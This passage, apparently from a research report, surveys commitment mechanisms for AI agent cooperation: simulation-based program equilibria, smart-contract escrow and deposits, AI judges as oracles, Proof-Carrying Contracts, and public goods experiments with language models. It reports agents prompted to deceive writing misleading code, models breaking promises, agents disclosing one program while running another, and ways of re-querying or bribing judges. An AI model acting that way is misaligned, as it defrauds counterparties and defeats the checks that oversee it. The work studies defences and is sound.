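Cooper and colleagues propose a solution that lets each program reconstruct who defected first. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. If the count is five, it behaves as if it were in the sixth round of a repeated game. It works out the earlier rounds by running every program, itself included, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Removing these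 numbers lowers the count, so every chain of runs reaches zero and stops. No program can determine whether it is running for real or inside another program's reconstruction.

In the ten-agent game, the agents could then use the rule "contribute if everyone contributed in all earlier rounds". With ε at 1%, a program that always defects free-rides only when the count is zero, so its average payoff is about 1.03.

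These programs would be extremely slow if they ran every reconstruction separately, because each one contains others and their number grows exponentially. But most are duplicates, so a program can store the results and reuse them. With ten players there are only ten different runs for each round, which means about 990 runs on average at an ε of 1%. Cooper and colleagues prove that with stored results the average running time is finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, as long as each program's rule for choosing an action is quick to compute.

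They also prove a folk theorem for these programs. With a small enough ε, the programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could produce together, provided that each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Because the random numbers are shared, this includes outcomes in which the players coordinate at random, such as taking turns to free-ride.

### Without shared random numbers

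If each program has only its own random numbers, a player can make its defections hard to detect. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any two pirates can enforce an equal split by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves each pirate with 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program picks one number in its random sequence, beyond those that the other programs remove when they reconstruct earlier rounds. It defects in every round if this number is below 0.75, and otherwise cooperates in every round. When the second pirate runs this program with its own random numbers, it has a 25% chance of seeing only cooperation. The third pirate has the same chance, independently of the second. The two therefore often fail to hire lawyers at the same time, and what they see is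 independent of what the first pirate actually does. The first pirate gets at least 10.66 on average, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

With shared random numbers, the first pirate could not do this. The others would see the same number it uses, or they would notice that its program had used private numbers and could punish it for that.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs of the general type they consider cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. But their own programs can, apart from borderline cases, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. The three-player punishment example is such a game, and cooperation is stable there if ε is at most one sixth. The ten-agent game is another, because each contributed unit adds 0.3 whatever the other agents do. The result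 does not cover games like funding a streetlight that needs a minimum total, because the payoffs there are not sums of this kind.

### What disclosure means for a neural network

These programs are short texts with a clear meaning, whereas an AI agent built on a neural network consists mainly of billions of numbers. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a program. Running it is easier, since another agent can do that without understanding it. But the other agents would need a copy of the network or access to it, and developers may not want to give competitors either.

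A test run is also informative only if the network can't distinguish it from the real decision. Duclaux and colleagues make this point about black-box testing, in which one agent sees only how another behaves on a set of test inputs. The tested agent can behave differently on every other input without the tester noticing.

They prove a more general result for two players. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. Then the equilibria in which players don't choose programs at random lead to exactly the same outcomes as the original game has without disclosure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. Disclosure is therefore worthless if an agent can show one program and run another. Outside evidence has to show that the agent is running the program it disclosed. One source of such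 evidence is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware reports what software it has loaded.

That evidence can be imperfect. Suppose an agent in the ten-agent game shows the agreed program but runs one that defects, and the others cancel the agreement if they discover this before contributing. The payoffs are the same as for an agent that refuses to sign and hopes for a second contract, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of escaping detection is above 74%. A check that catches more than 26% of such switches therefore deters cheating.

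Partial knowledge of another agent can also support cooperation. An agent might know only that another runs on the same base model, or have seen its answers to a few questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program its opponent is. The program cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. In their experiments with eight programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency raised both the highest level of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the level that emerged when successful programs spread, except in some narrow ranges where transparency was low.

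With full transparency, every randomly chosen starting population in the main experiment ended in complete cooperation, although everyone defecting was still an equilibrium. The limited FairBot was present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. But the researchers chose the eight programs, and a population of deployed agents could contain very different ones.

Agents built on neural networks could avoid some of these problems by writing a short program and letting it make the decision. Other agents then need to inspect only that program, as long as it controls the agent's contribution.

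### Language models in program games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. For the reading test, they used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

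OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy on the original code. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising familiar strategies by name. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and other models that don't reason at length by default came close when prompted to think step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

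An accuracy of 88% is not very good for a unanimous promise. If an agent has to judge nine other programs and its errors are independent, it judges all nine correctly only 32% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need an accuracy of almost 99% per program. The models in the test are all from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better. But the test was easier than a real program game, because the opponent's behaviour was fixed and did not depend on anyone's code.

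In the second test, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, an agent could see its opponent's program from the previous stage. When the new program ran, it also received the opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

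The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed mainly to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Agents told to avoid deception mostly wrote programs that defended against the opponent's previous strategy, and they lost only a moderate amount to the other types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type of agent would spread if successful agents became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of non-deceptive agents and populations of deceptive agents were each stable. In a more complicated game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both other types.

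The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped the code-reading parts and settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves, such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each stage had ten rounds, so these programs could retaliate, which they couldn't do in a game played only once. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about reciprocity between language models than about conditional promises.

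It also involved only two players at a time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner expect that larger groups could behave differently, for instance if two agents team up against a third. They cite an earlier experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's strategies did not converge on cooperation.

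## Carrying out the promise with escrow and smart contracts

An agent that cannot prove what it will do can still put money at stake. A smart contract, a type of blockchain program that Chan and colleagues favour, can hold that money without a bank or lawyer. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly so that none can change it alone. Anyone can read the program and see how much money it holds, and it releases the money only under the conditions in its code. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that AI agents need such contracts because they can't be taken to court.

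A unanimous assurance contract for the ten-agent game could look like this:

```
members = [agent 1, agent 2, ..., agent 10]
deposit = 0.8
sign_by = Monday noon
act_by  = Friday noon

when an agent signs:
    reject unless it is in members, has not signed before,
        pays the deposit, and the time is before sign_by
    record its signature

at sign_by:
    if all members have signed: the contract is active
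    otherwise: return all deposits and stop

at act_by, if the contract is active:
    for each member:
        if the judge reports that it contributed: return its deposit
        otherwise: forfeit its deposit
```

The judge is whoever or whatever reports each agent's actions to the contract. If the contribution is money, the contract doesn't need a judge. Each agent pays in its unit when it signs, and the contract either passes all ten units to the project or returns them, so no agent can defect after signing. Deposits matter when agents promise something the contract cannot hold, such as work, data or restraint.

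Signing has a small cost in either version, because it ties up money and blockchains charge for transactions. A refund bonus can offset this cost.

### How large the deposit has to be

With a judge that catches every defector, the deposit only has to exceed the 0.7 that a defector gains, as in Gerber and Wichardt's scheme. If the judge catches defectors with probability q, a defector loses q × deposit on average, so defecting doesn't pay if

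deposit > 0.7 / q.

If each agent has only one unit to cover both its deposit and its contribution, the largest contribution the contract can secure is q / (q + 0.7).

| Chance of catching a defector | Deposit must exceed | Largest contribution from an agent with one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 7.00 | 0.13 |

A judge may also wrongly accuse agents that contributed. If this happens with probability f, the deposit must exceed 0.7 / (q − f). If a judge catches 90% of defectors and wrongly accuses 10% of contributors, the deposit must be about 0.88, and an honest signer loses 0.09 on average, which is small compared with the gain of 2.0. But if the judge catches only 50% and wrongly accuses 40%, the deposit rises to 7.0 and an honest signer loses 2.8 on average. This is more than the gain, so it should not sign. The contract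 could share forfeited deposits among the other members to make up for these losses, but then every member would profit from a false accusation against someone else.

A deposit fixed in advance can also turn out to be too small. In the ten-agent game, a deposit of 0.8 would not stop an agent that discovered on Wednesday that it could gain 20 by defecting. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), an early case for giving AI agents blockchain-based commitments, distinguishes commitments that cryptography makes impossible to break from those that rely on monitoring and penalties. Most real systems used penalties, because cryptographic proofs made even small neural networks run 10 to 20 times slower. But the paper argues that penalties work badly when breaking a promise occasionally brings a very large gain. Sun and colleagues, who all worked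 in the blockchain industry, mention a $20 million loss from an attack on such a weakness.

### Actions the contract cannot see

To check promised work or restraint, a smart contract needs a source of information from outside its blockchain, called an oracle. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests using AI judges as oracles for complicated tasks. The judge would check the agent's work against the contract's terms and return a pass or a fail, and the contract would pay accordingly. An agent would also place a bond in escrow before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

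Agents then have a reason to manipulate the judge. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges, with strict tests of their performance and protection against malicious inputs. One simple way to manipulate a judge is to ask again. If a judge catches a defector 90% of the time and each verdict is independent, a defector that can ask five times has a 41% chance of passing at least once, which raises the necessary deposit from 0.78 to 1.19. Ciliberto and colleagues prevent this in their contracts by having the parties choose a model and a prompt when they sign and by recording the model's first verdict. But a wrong verdict also stands unless the contract specifies what new evidence can reopen the case.

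A defector might also bribe the judge. It would pay up to the whole deposit for a false report, so a larger deposit makes larger bribes worthwhile. Sun and colleagues describe how intermediaries that vouch for what an agent is running can similarly take bribes at no risk if no single agent can prove that they lied. A majority vote of three judges would force a defector to bribe two of them. It would also raise the chance of catching a defector from 90% to 97% if the judges err independently. Judges built on the same model probably would not err independently, and three judges cost more than one.

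### One owner with several agents

A false name on the member list is mostly a burden to its owner, because every name needs its own deposit and contribution. Unlisted agents are a bigger problem. Suppose ten developers promise to hold back from a risky activity. One of them could sign with its listed agent and continue the activity through another agent that nobody connects with it. The judge would see that the listed agent had kept its promise, and would return the deposit. The chance of catching a defector therefore also depends on the chance of tracing the second agent to its owner. If that happens only half the time, the deposit must exceed 1.4 even with a perfect judge.

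Tracing agents to their owners is already difficult. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them.

The usual remedy is to tie every agent to a verified owner. Tomašev and colleagues would require this of every agent entering a market, including agents created by other agents. Somebody then has to run the register, owners lose their anonymity, and anyone who cannot get verified is shut out. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that the open internet has no widely trusted body to issue them. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been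 cancelled, which matters for contracts that last months. Xu instead favours letting an agent create its own identity by generating a cryptographic key, without a human sponsor. That would make joining easy, but a list of "everyone" would then contain only keys, with no verified owners attached.

### Signing order and deadlines

An agent that signs last never has money tied up in a contract that fails. All ten agents may therefore wait until just before the deadline, when one slow connection can make the agreement fail. To prevent this, the contract could extend the deadline by an hour whenever a new signature arrives. The tenth signature completes the list, so there can be at most nine extensions, but early signers' deposits stay locked for longer.

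If agents can withdraw before the deadline, the others learn little from an early signature. The pseudocode has no way to withdraw, so an agent that signs is committed until noon on Monday. If its circumstances change, it still has to wait until then, and if everyone else has signed, it must contribute or lose its deposit.

Sun and colleagues explain that whoever decides the order in which transactions enter a blockchain can see other agents' moves first and insert a transaction just before or after them. Agents might also attack the network to stop others' commitments from arriving. Unanimous contracts are especially vulnerable to this, because an attacker needs to delay only one of the ten signatures past the deadline. That is harder if the signing period lasts several days instead of several minutes.

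A member that gains nothing from the project can also block the contract without losing anything by not signing, and a competitor of the other nine may want them to fail. The organiser could charge a fee for a place on the list and keep it if the agent then fails to sign. With a fee of 0.5, an agent that joined only to block the contract would end with 0.5 instead of 1.0. But the fee would also penalise an agent that crashes before it can sign, and it wouldn't stop an agent from staying off the list and free-riding if the others go ahead.

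### Side contracts

Agents can use smart contracts to change the incentives in other contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this by treating a contract as a move in the game. A player who deploys a contract publicly rules out some of its own later actions. This can make an otherwise empty threat credible. Deploying first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy a contract that commits it to nothing.

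Suppose that before anyone signs in the ten-agent game, one agent deploys a side contract that prevents it from signing unless each of the other nine agrees to pay it 1.9 from the proceeds. Each of the nine would end with 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1 by agreeing and 1.0 by refusing, so they agree, and the first agent ends with 20.1. Without the side contract, the nine could ignore the demand, because the first agent would lose 2.0 by not signing. They could also defeat the demand by binding themselves to reject such payments before the first agent deploys its contract. Sun and colleagues report that learning agents have arrived at similar outcomes, in which one agent proposes a contract that gives it nearly all the gain.

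The total in this example is still 30, but side contracts can also break a contract that works without them. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, compare two published contracts for buying goods online. One is safe, but under the other, a seller with a side contract can force the buyer to reject goods that have already arrived, so the buyer loses its deposit. They also describe an attack on the auctions that decide which transactions enter a blockchain next. One user secures a place for almost nothing and forces most or all of the others into a lottery for the remaining places. All the users gain, but the operators who keep the blockchain running lose income. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) finds an attack in a game with several vendors and one buyer. If they deploy contracts in a fixed order, the first vendor can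 get its best possible payoff through an equilibrium that does not exist without contracts.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "side contract resilient" if its equilibrium stays the same when every player can deploy a contract. A computer can check this efficiently for two players who see each other's moves, but they show that the check is hard in general. An organiser could leave less time for side contracts by announcing the terms and collecting signatures within minutes, but would then lose the protection against delayed messages that a long signing period provides.

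### Mistakes in the code

In June 2016 an attacker took cryptocurrency then worth about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Landis and Schwartzbach recount that the code did not do what its designers intended. Ethereum's developers rewrote the blockchain's software to undo the damage, and the blockchain split in two.

Short contracts can have serious mistakes too. If the pseudocode counted ten signatures without checking whether an agent had already signed, one member could sign twice to make up for another that had refused. The version above has a different flaw, because if the judge never reports, every member forfeits its deposit, including those that contributed. Returning the deposits in that case would protect honest members, but it would also give defectors a reason to stop the judge from reporting.

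Programmers can prove that a contract matches its specification, but this takes a lot of work, and most contracts have no such proof. These proofs also don't usually cover strategic behaviour such as side contracts. Another remedy is to let somebody correct the code later. Anyone who can correct the code can also change the terms, so the members have to trust that person with their deposits. They could require all ten signatures for any change, but then a member that profits from a mistake can block the correction.

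### Owners who step in

An owner can shut its agent down, change its instructions or take back its money. None of these affects a unit that the contract already holds. If the agent has instead promised an action, the deposit should come from the owner's money, so that the owner loses it if the agent doesn't act, whether or not the agent was willing to.

This means an owner could lose its deposit for stopping an agent, even with good reason. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to halt any agent safely, but the risk of losing a deposit may make an owner hesitate. The contract could excuse a shutdown ordered by an outside overseer, but it should not excuse one ordered by the owner, because any owner could then avoid its obligations by declaring an emergency.

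Sometimes an agent signs a deal its owner didn't want. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during negotiations, but the agent, having checked it only at the start, closes a deal above the corrected limit. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the terms before committing, and that owners get a period to intervene before a deal becomes final.

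Reid and colleagues treat smart contracts as one safeguard among several against agents that negotiate in bad faith. Organisations that share a platform can also agree on standards of conduct, named arbitrators, rules of evidence and cancellation periods for valuable deals. They can keep a shared log in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature doesn't prove the record is true, but the organisation cannot later deny having vouched for it. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to impose such arrangements.

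Reid and colleagues note that arbitration and cancellation work only at human speed. In a unanimous contract, the safest time for a cancellation period is between the last signature and the first contribution. If an owner cancels then, the contract can return all the deposits, and nobody has lost a contribution. But the period also gives every owner another chance to stop the agreement, which matters most in large groups.

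### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Deposits penalize an agent after it breaks a promise, whereas Ciliberto and colleagues' method checks each action before it happens. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa within 30 days.

1. The two sides write the terms in a language that a computer can check. Spending must stay within €2,000, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model that both sides have chosen. The goal is to have all three nights booked and the visa granted.
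2. The agency's agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. Before signing, both sides verify that the machine is running the agreed version of the Airlock. The agent can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract lists.
3. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a mathematical proof that doing so will not break the terms.
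4. A small program checks the proof. If it is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.
5. When the agent proves that the goal has been met, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or the 30 days run out, the Airlock refunds the family.

The second step relies on remote attestation. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it with a built-in key. The other side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. *Conditional Recall* reports that this kind of protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. It also lists attacks that infer secrets from a program's timing or memory use.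 An attacker who obtained the signing key could sign a false fingerprint, making it appear that a machine is running the agreed program when it is not.

The proof in the third step has to cover everything the agent cannot see or predict. Let v be what the agent sees, and let C(s) mean that a state of affairs s satisfies the terms. Let D(s, s′) mean that the action could lead from s to s′, including partway through. For every s that satisfies the terms and looks like v to the agent, the proof must show

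C(s′) for every s′ with D(s, s′).

It must also show that the description D covers the action, since otherwise the condition would be true only because there were no cases to check. For instance, if the agent has spent €900, it can prove that a booking with a maximum charge of €1,100 is safe, but not one with a maximum of €1,200. The situation may change while the agent works on its proof, so the proof must also allow for a set number of the Airlock's routine steps. If the agent takes longer than that, its request expires.

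In the example, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. Later it reads an email telling it to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that action too. No valid proof exists for either action, so the Airlock does not have to recognise the conflict of interest or the fraud.

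Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. The contract can end only in one of the agreed ways, and if it has a deadline, the payment or the termination procedure begins by then. They checked the proofs in Lean. The proofs do not guarantee that the agent will finish the job or that a bank will complete a payment the Airlock has ordered.

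None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs as designed.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen while a tool is in use.
- The Airlock's own routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between the agent's actions.
- The Airlock's records remain true of the outside world.
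- The written terms protect what the parties actually care about.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

The assumption about records brings back the oracle problem, since the Airlock relies entirely on what hotels, banks and consulates report. The written terms can also fail in simpler ways. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, allows a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents can find the necessary proofs in time, and an agent that can't find a proof can't take even a harmless action.

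### From one agent to ten

Ciliberto and colleagues defer the case of several agents with shared resources to a second paper, but part of a unanimous version would be easy to add. The Airlock's starting routine already checks that the escrow is in place and that enough time remains, and it returns what it holds if either check fails. It could also check that all ten agents have signed.

The Airlock can stop an agent from doing something forbidden but can't make it do something useful, so it suits promises of restraint better than promises to contribute. It can collect a contribution of money before the contract starts, but a promise of work still needs a deposit that the agent forfeits if it misses the deadline.

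The agents would also interfere with each other's proofs. At present, a proof is valid only if no other tool has run since the agent last looked. If ten agents shared one Airlock under this rule, each action by one would invalidate the proofs the other nine were preparing. To avoid this, each proof would have to allow for anything the other agents might do in the meantime, which makes proofs harder to find.

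If each of the ten agents had its own Airlock, each would have to verify the other nine, for 90 checks in all. The contract would also need a rule for an Airlock that stops working midway. If its failure released the other agents, any owner could end the agreement by unplugging a machine after the others had contributed. If it didn't, the other nine would remain bound while the tenth was free to break the agreement.

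An Airlock also does not constrain an owner's other agents. The ten developers could each run a listed agent inside an Airlock and carry on the forbidden activity outside it. To prevent this, the Airlock would have to control a resource the activity needs, such as a large computing cluster, so that no agent could use that resource without a proof. Every developer would have to hand over control before the contract started, and somebody would have to verify that none of them had another cluster.

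## Experiments with language-model agents

An escrow contract or a mediator helps only if agents would otherwise free-ride and can recognise an agreement worth joining. But a language model trained to be helpful might contribute without any agreement, and a less capable one might reject an agreement that would benefit it.

### Free riding without an agreement

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and every contributed token became 1.6 tokens, which the group shared equally. Each round, agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

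OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. Four models without this training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, never contributed so little. The reasoning model o3-mini was an exception. At its medium setting, it also never contributed five tokens or fewer, but it averaged only 11, compared with 19 for Llama.

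*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models free-ride whether or not they reason. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In dilemmas played only once, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but free-rode about 80% of the time in a public goods game.

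The instructions probably explain part of the change. GPT-4o never free-rode in the 2025 study, where the prompts gave agents no goal and the game lasted 15 rounds, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. But Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, found similar behaviour without such an instruction. They used five models' choices to estimate how much weight each gave to other players' payoffs. The estimate was close to zero for four models, including GPT-5.4, and clearly positive only for GPT-4o. In one-off games, then, newer models behave much like the self-interested agents the theory assumes.

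### Testing a mediator

Tewolde and colleagues used four games in which every player gains if all cooperate:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A public goods game with three players.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both players get the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

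The prompts replaced the names of the games and actions with neutral labels so that models could not simply recall a famous answer. Every combination of the six models played each game three times, which came to more than 50,000 decisions.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round. With reputation, players met new partners and saw some of those partners' history. With mediation, players could let a program with a published rule decide for them. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions.

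Mediation and contracts began with two extra steps. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and all the players then voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Without this vote, the players would have had to settle on the same proposal by themselves.

A proposed mediator specified one action for each number of players that might delegate to it. In the public goods game, the rule "contribute if three delegate, otherwise keep" is a unanimity-conditioned commitment, which a player makes by delegating. Mediation is therefore the closest test so far of such commitments among language models. The contracts also needed every player's signature, but each player still chose its own action after signing, and the contract changed only the payoff from that action.

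The table gives average scores across the four games. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' history | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own history | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
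| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a calculation that starts with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more. Without a mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With a unanimous mediator, the calculation instead favors models that delegate, because they earn the full gain when they meet each other, while a model that refuses gets nothing extra from anyone. The calculation only reweights these six models, so it does not cover a new model trained to exploit the others.

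Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, warns that the scores apply to the particular versions of each mechanism tested. The vote may explain some of the success of mediation and contracts, and reputation might have done better if the agents could have agreed on how to judge one another's past behaviour. He suggests that contracts and mediators may also be easier for a model to understand than a long history of other agents' games.

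### From two players to three

The three-player game resembles the ten-agent game. Each player has one unit, and every contributed unit returns 0.5 to each of the three. Each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1.0 if nobody does.

Delegation by everyone is an equilibrium here only if the mediator requires all three players to delegate before it contributes. If it also contributes when only two delegate, the third gets 2.0 by staying out and 1.5 by delegating, so that player stays out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, delegation by everyone was a Nash equilibrium under 80–89% of the mediators the models proposed. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, proposals from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were the most likely to fail.

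In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. Mediation in the public goods game was one of two exceptions. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to winning mediators. Players accepted winning contracts more reliably.

In both games below, the score equals the share of players who cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma (two players) | Public goods (three players) | Public goods, after selection |
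|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Adding a third player roughly halved cooperation under mediation but not under contracts. A unanimity condition should cause some decline. If each player independently delegates 91% of the time, both players in a pair will delegate 83% of the time, and all three players in a group will delegate 75% of the time. The actual figure for three players was 47%, so the extra player probably does not explain the whole decline. Another likely cause is that some models proposed weaker mediators. The two games also have different payoffs.

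Contracts may have held up better because they still work when a player makes a mistake. Suppose a contract pays each contributor 1 unit, half from each of the other two players. Contributing normally leaves a player 0.5 worse off, so the payment makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 1.5. If one player keeps its unit, it ends with 1.0 and the other two still get 1.5 each. With a mediator that requires unanimous delegation, if one player fails to delegate, everybody gets at most 1.0 unless somebody contributes independently.

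The same payments can also make a signer worse off. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than full cooperation pays. Claude's average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The kind of mediator they tested can't redistribute money this way.

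### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues also prove (Theorem 1) that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can each produce that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player's plan remains a best response at each later stage, whatever has happened so far. Repetition can do the same if another round is likely enough, and so can reputation with the fuller history.

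The proof for mediation uses a unanimous mediator, which plays the better outcome if everyone delegates and otherwise plays the delegating players' part of the original equilibrium. Each player proposes this mediator, votes only for it, and delegates only if it wins. A player that refuses to delegate can then get no more than its original equilibrium payoff, so it has no reason to refuse. The ten-agent game meets the theorem's condition because every agent prefers full cooperation to the game's only equilibrium.

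Tewolde and colleagues point out that the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. In their dilemmas, it is still a subgame perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract. Under the theorem, all these mechanisms are also equally capable, so it can't explain why mediation scored three times as high as the fuller version of reputation.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

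The models in CoopEval had to fit their proposals into a fixed form. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let pairs of models negotiate terms in conversation. Their test, CT-Bench, is a board game on a four-by-four grid whose squares are mostly red or blue. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so a player whose route crosses a colour they don't have needs the other's help. Players get 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing if they don't reach it.

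In one version of the game, players could swap chips immediately. In another, they could only promise to pay for each other's future moves, and they could break those promises. Without a contract, models broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Before play, the two models could negotiate one of three kinds of contract. A code contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and the game transferred the chips automatically. A plain-language contract covered similar terms, but a separate model read the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement applied. A points contract divided the reward for finishing. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

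| Contract | Joint score, promises | Both finished, promises | Joint score, immediate trades | Both finished, immediate trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 | 65% |
| Code | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 | 71% |
| Plain language | 0.75 | 57% | 0.73 | 53% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 | 66% |

(The joint score is a share of the highest total the two players could reach.)

Code contracts raised the joint score by 0.12 when players otherwise relied on promises, but by only 0.03 when they could trade immediately. The smaller gain makes sense because players who swap chips on the spot have less need to trust each other. The 0.12 gain is the better guide to agreements in which one agent has to act before another.

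Plain-language contracts did worse than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 46% of the time with a plain-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a code contract. Both kinds of contract usually left some squares uncovered on these boards, so the players still had to arrange extra help. Models with a plain-language contract proposed about half as many of these extra arrangements, and when they declined one, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason. Enforcement errors were too rare to explain the result, with only three in the 1,155 moves that the judging model approved under a contract. The plain-language contracts also covered about as many squares as the code contracts did.

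On half of the boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not. Code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. An agent with a good alternative may therefore have little reason to sign, even when signing would greatly help the others.

### Agreements without enforcement

Huang and colleagues separate the effect of making an agreement from the effect of enforcing it. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player also chose between high and low effort, which no contract could observe. The models discussed a contract and voted on it. In some games a program enforced the contract, and in others the models knew it would not be enforced. The table shows how often games ended in the best joint outcome, averaged over five models.

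| Contract | Told to maximise own payoff | Given no goal | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Plain language, not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Code, enforced | 39% | 87% | 100% |

Models with no stated goal rarely reached the best outcome without an agreement but usually reached it with one, even if nobody enforced the agreement. Models told to pursue their own payoff mostly ignored unenforced agreements. An agent negotiating with rivals on a company's behalf probably has instructions closer to those of the second group, so the other parties would be unwise to rely on its unenforced promises.

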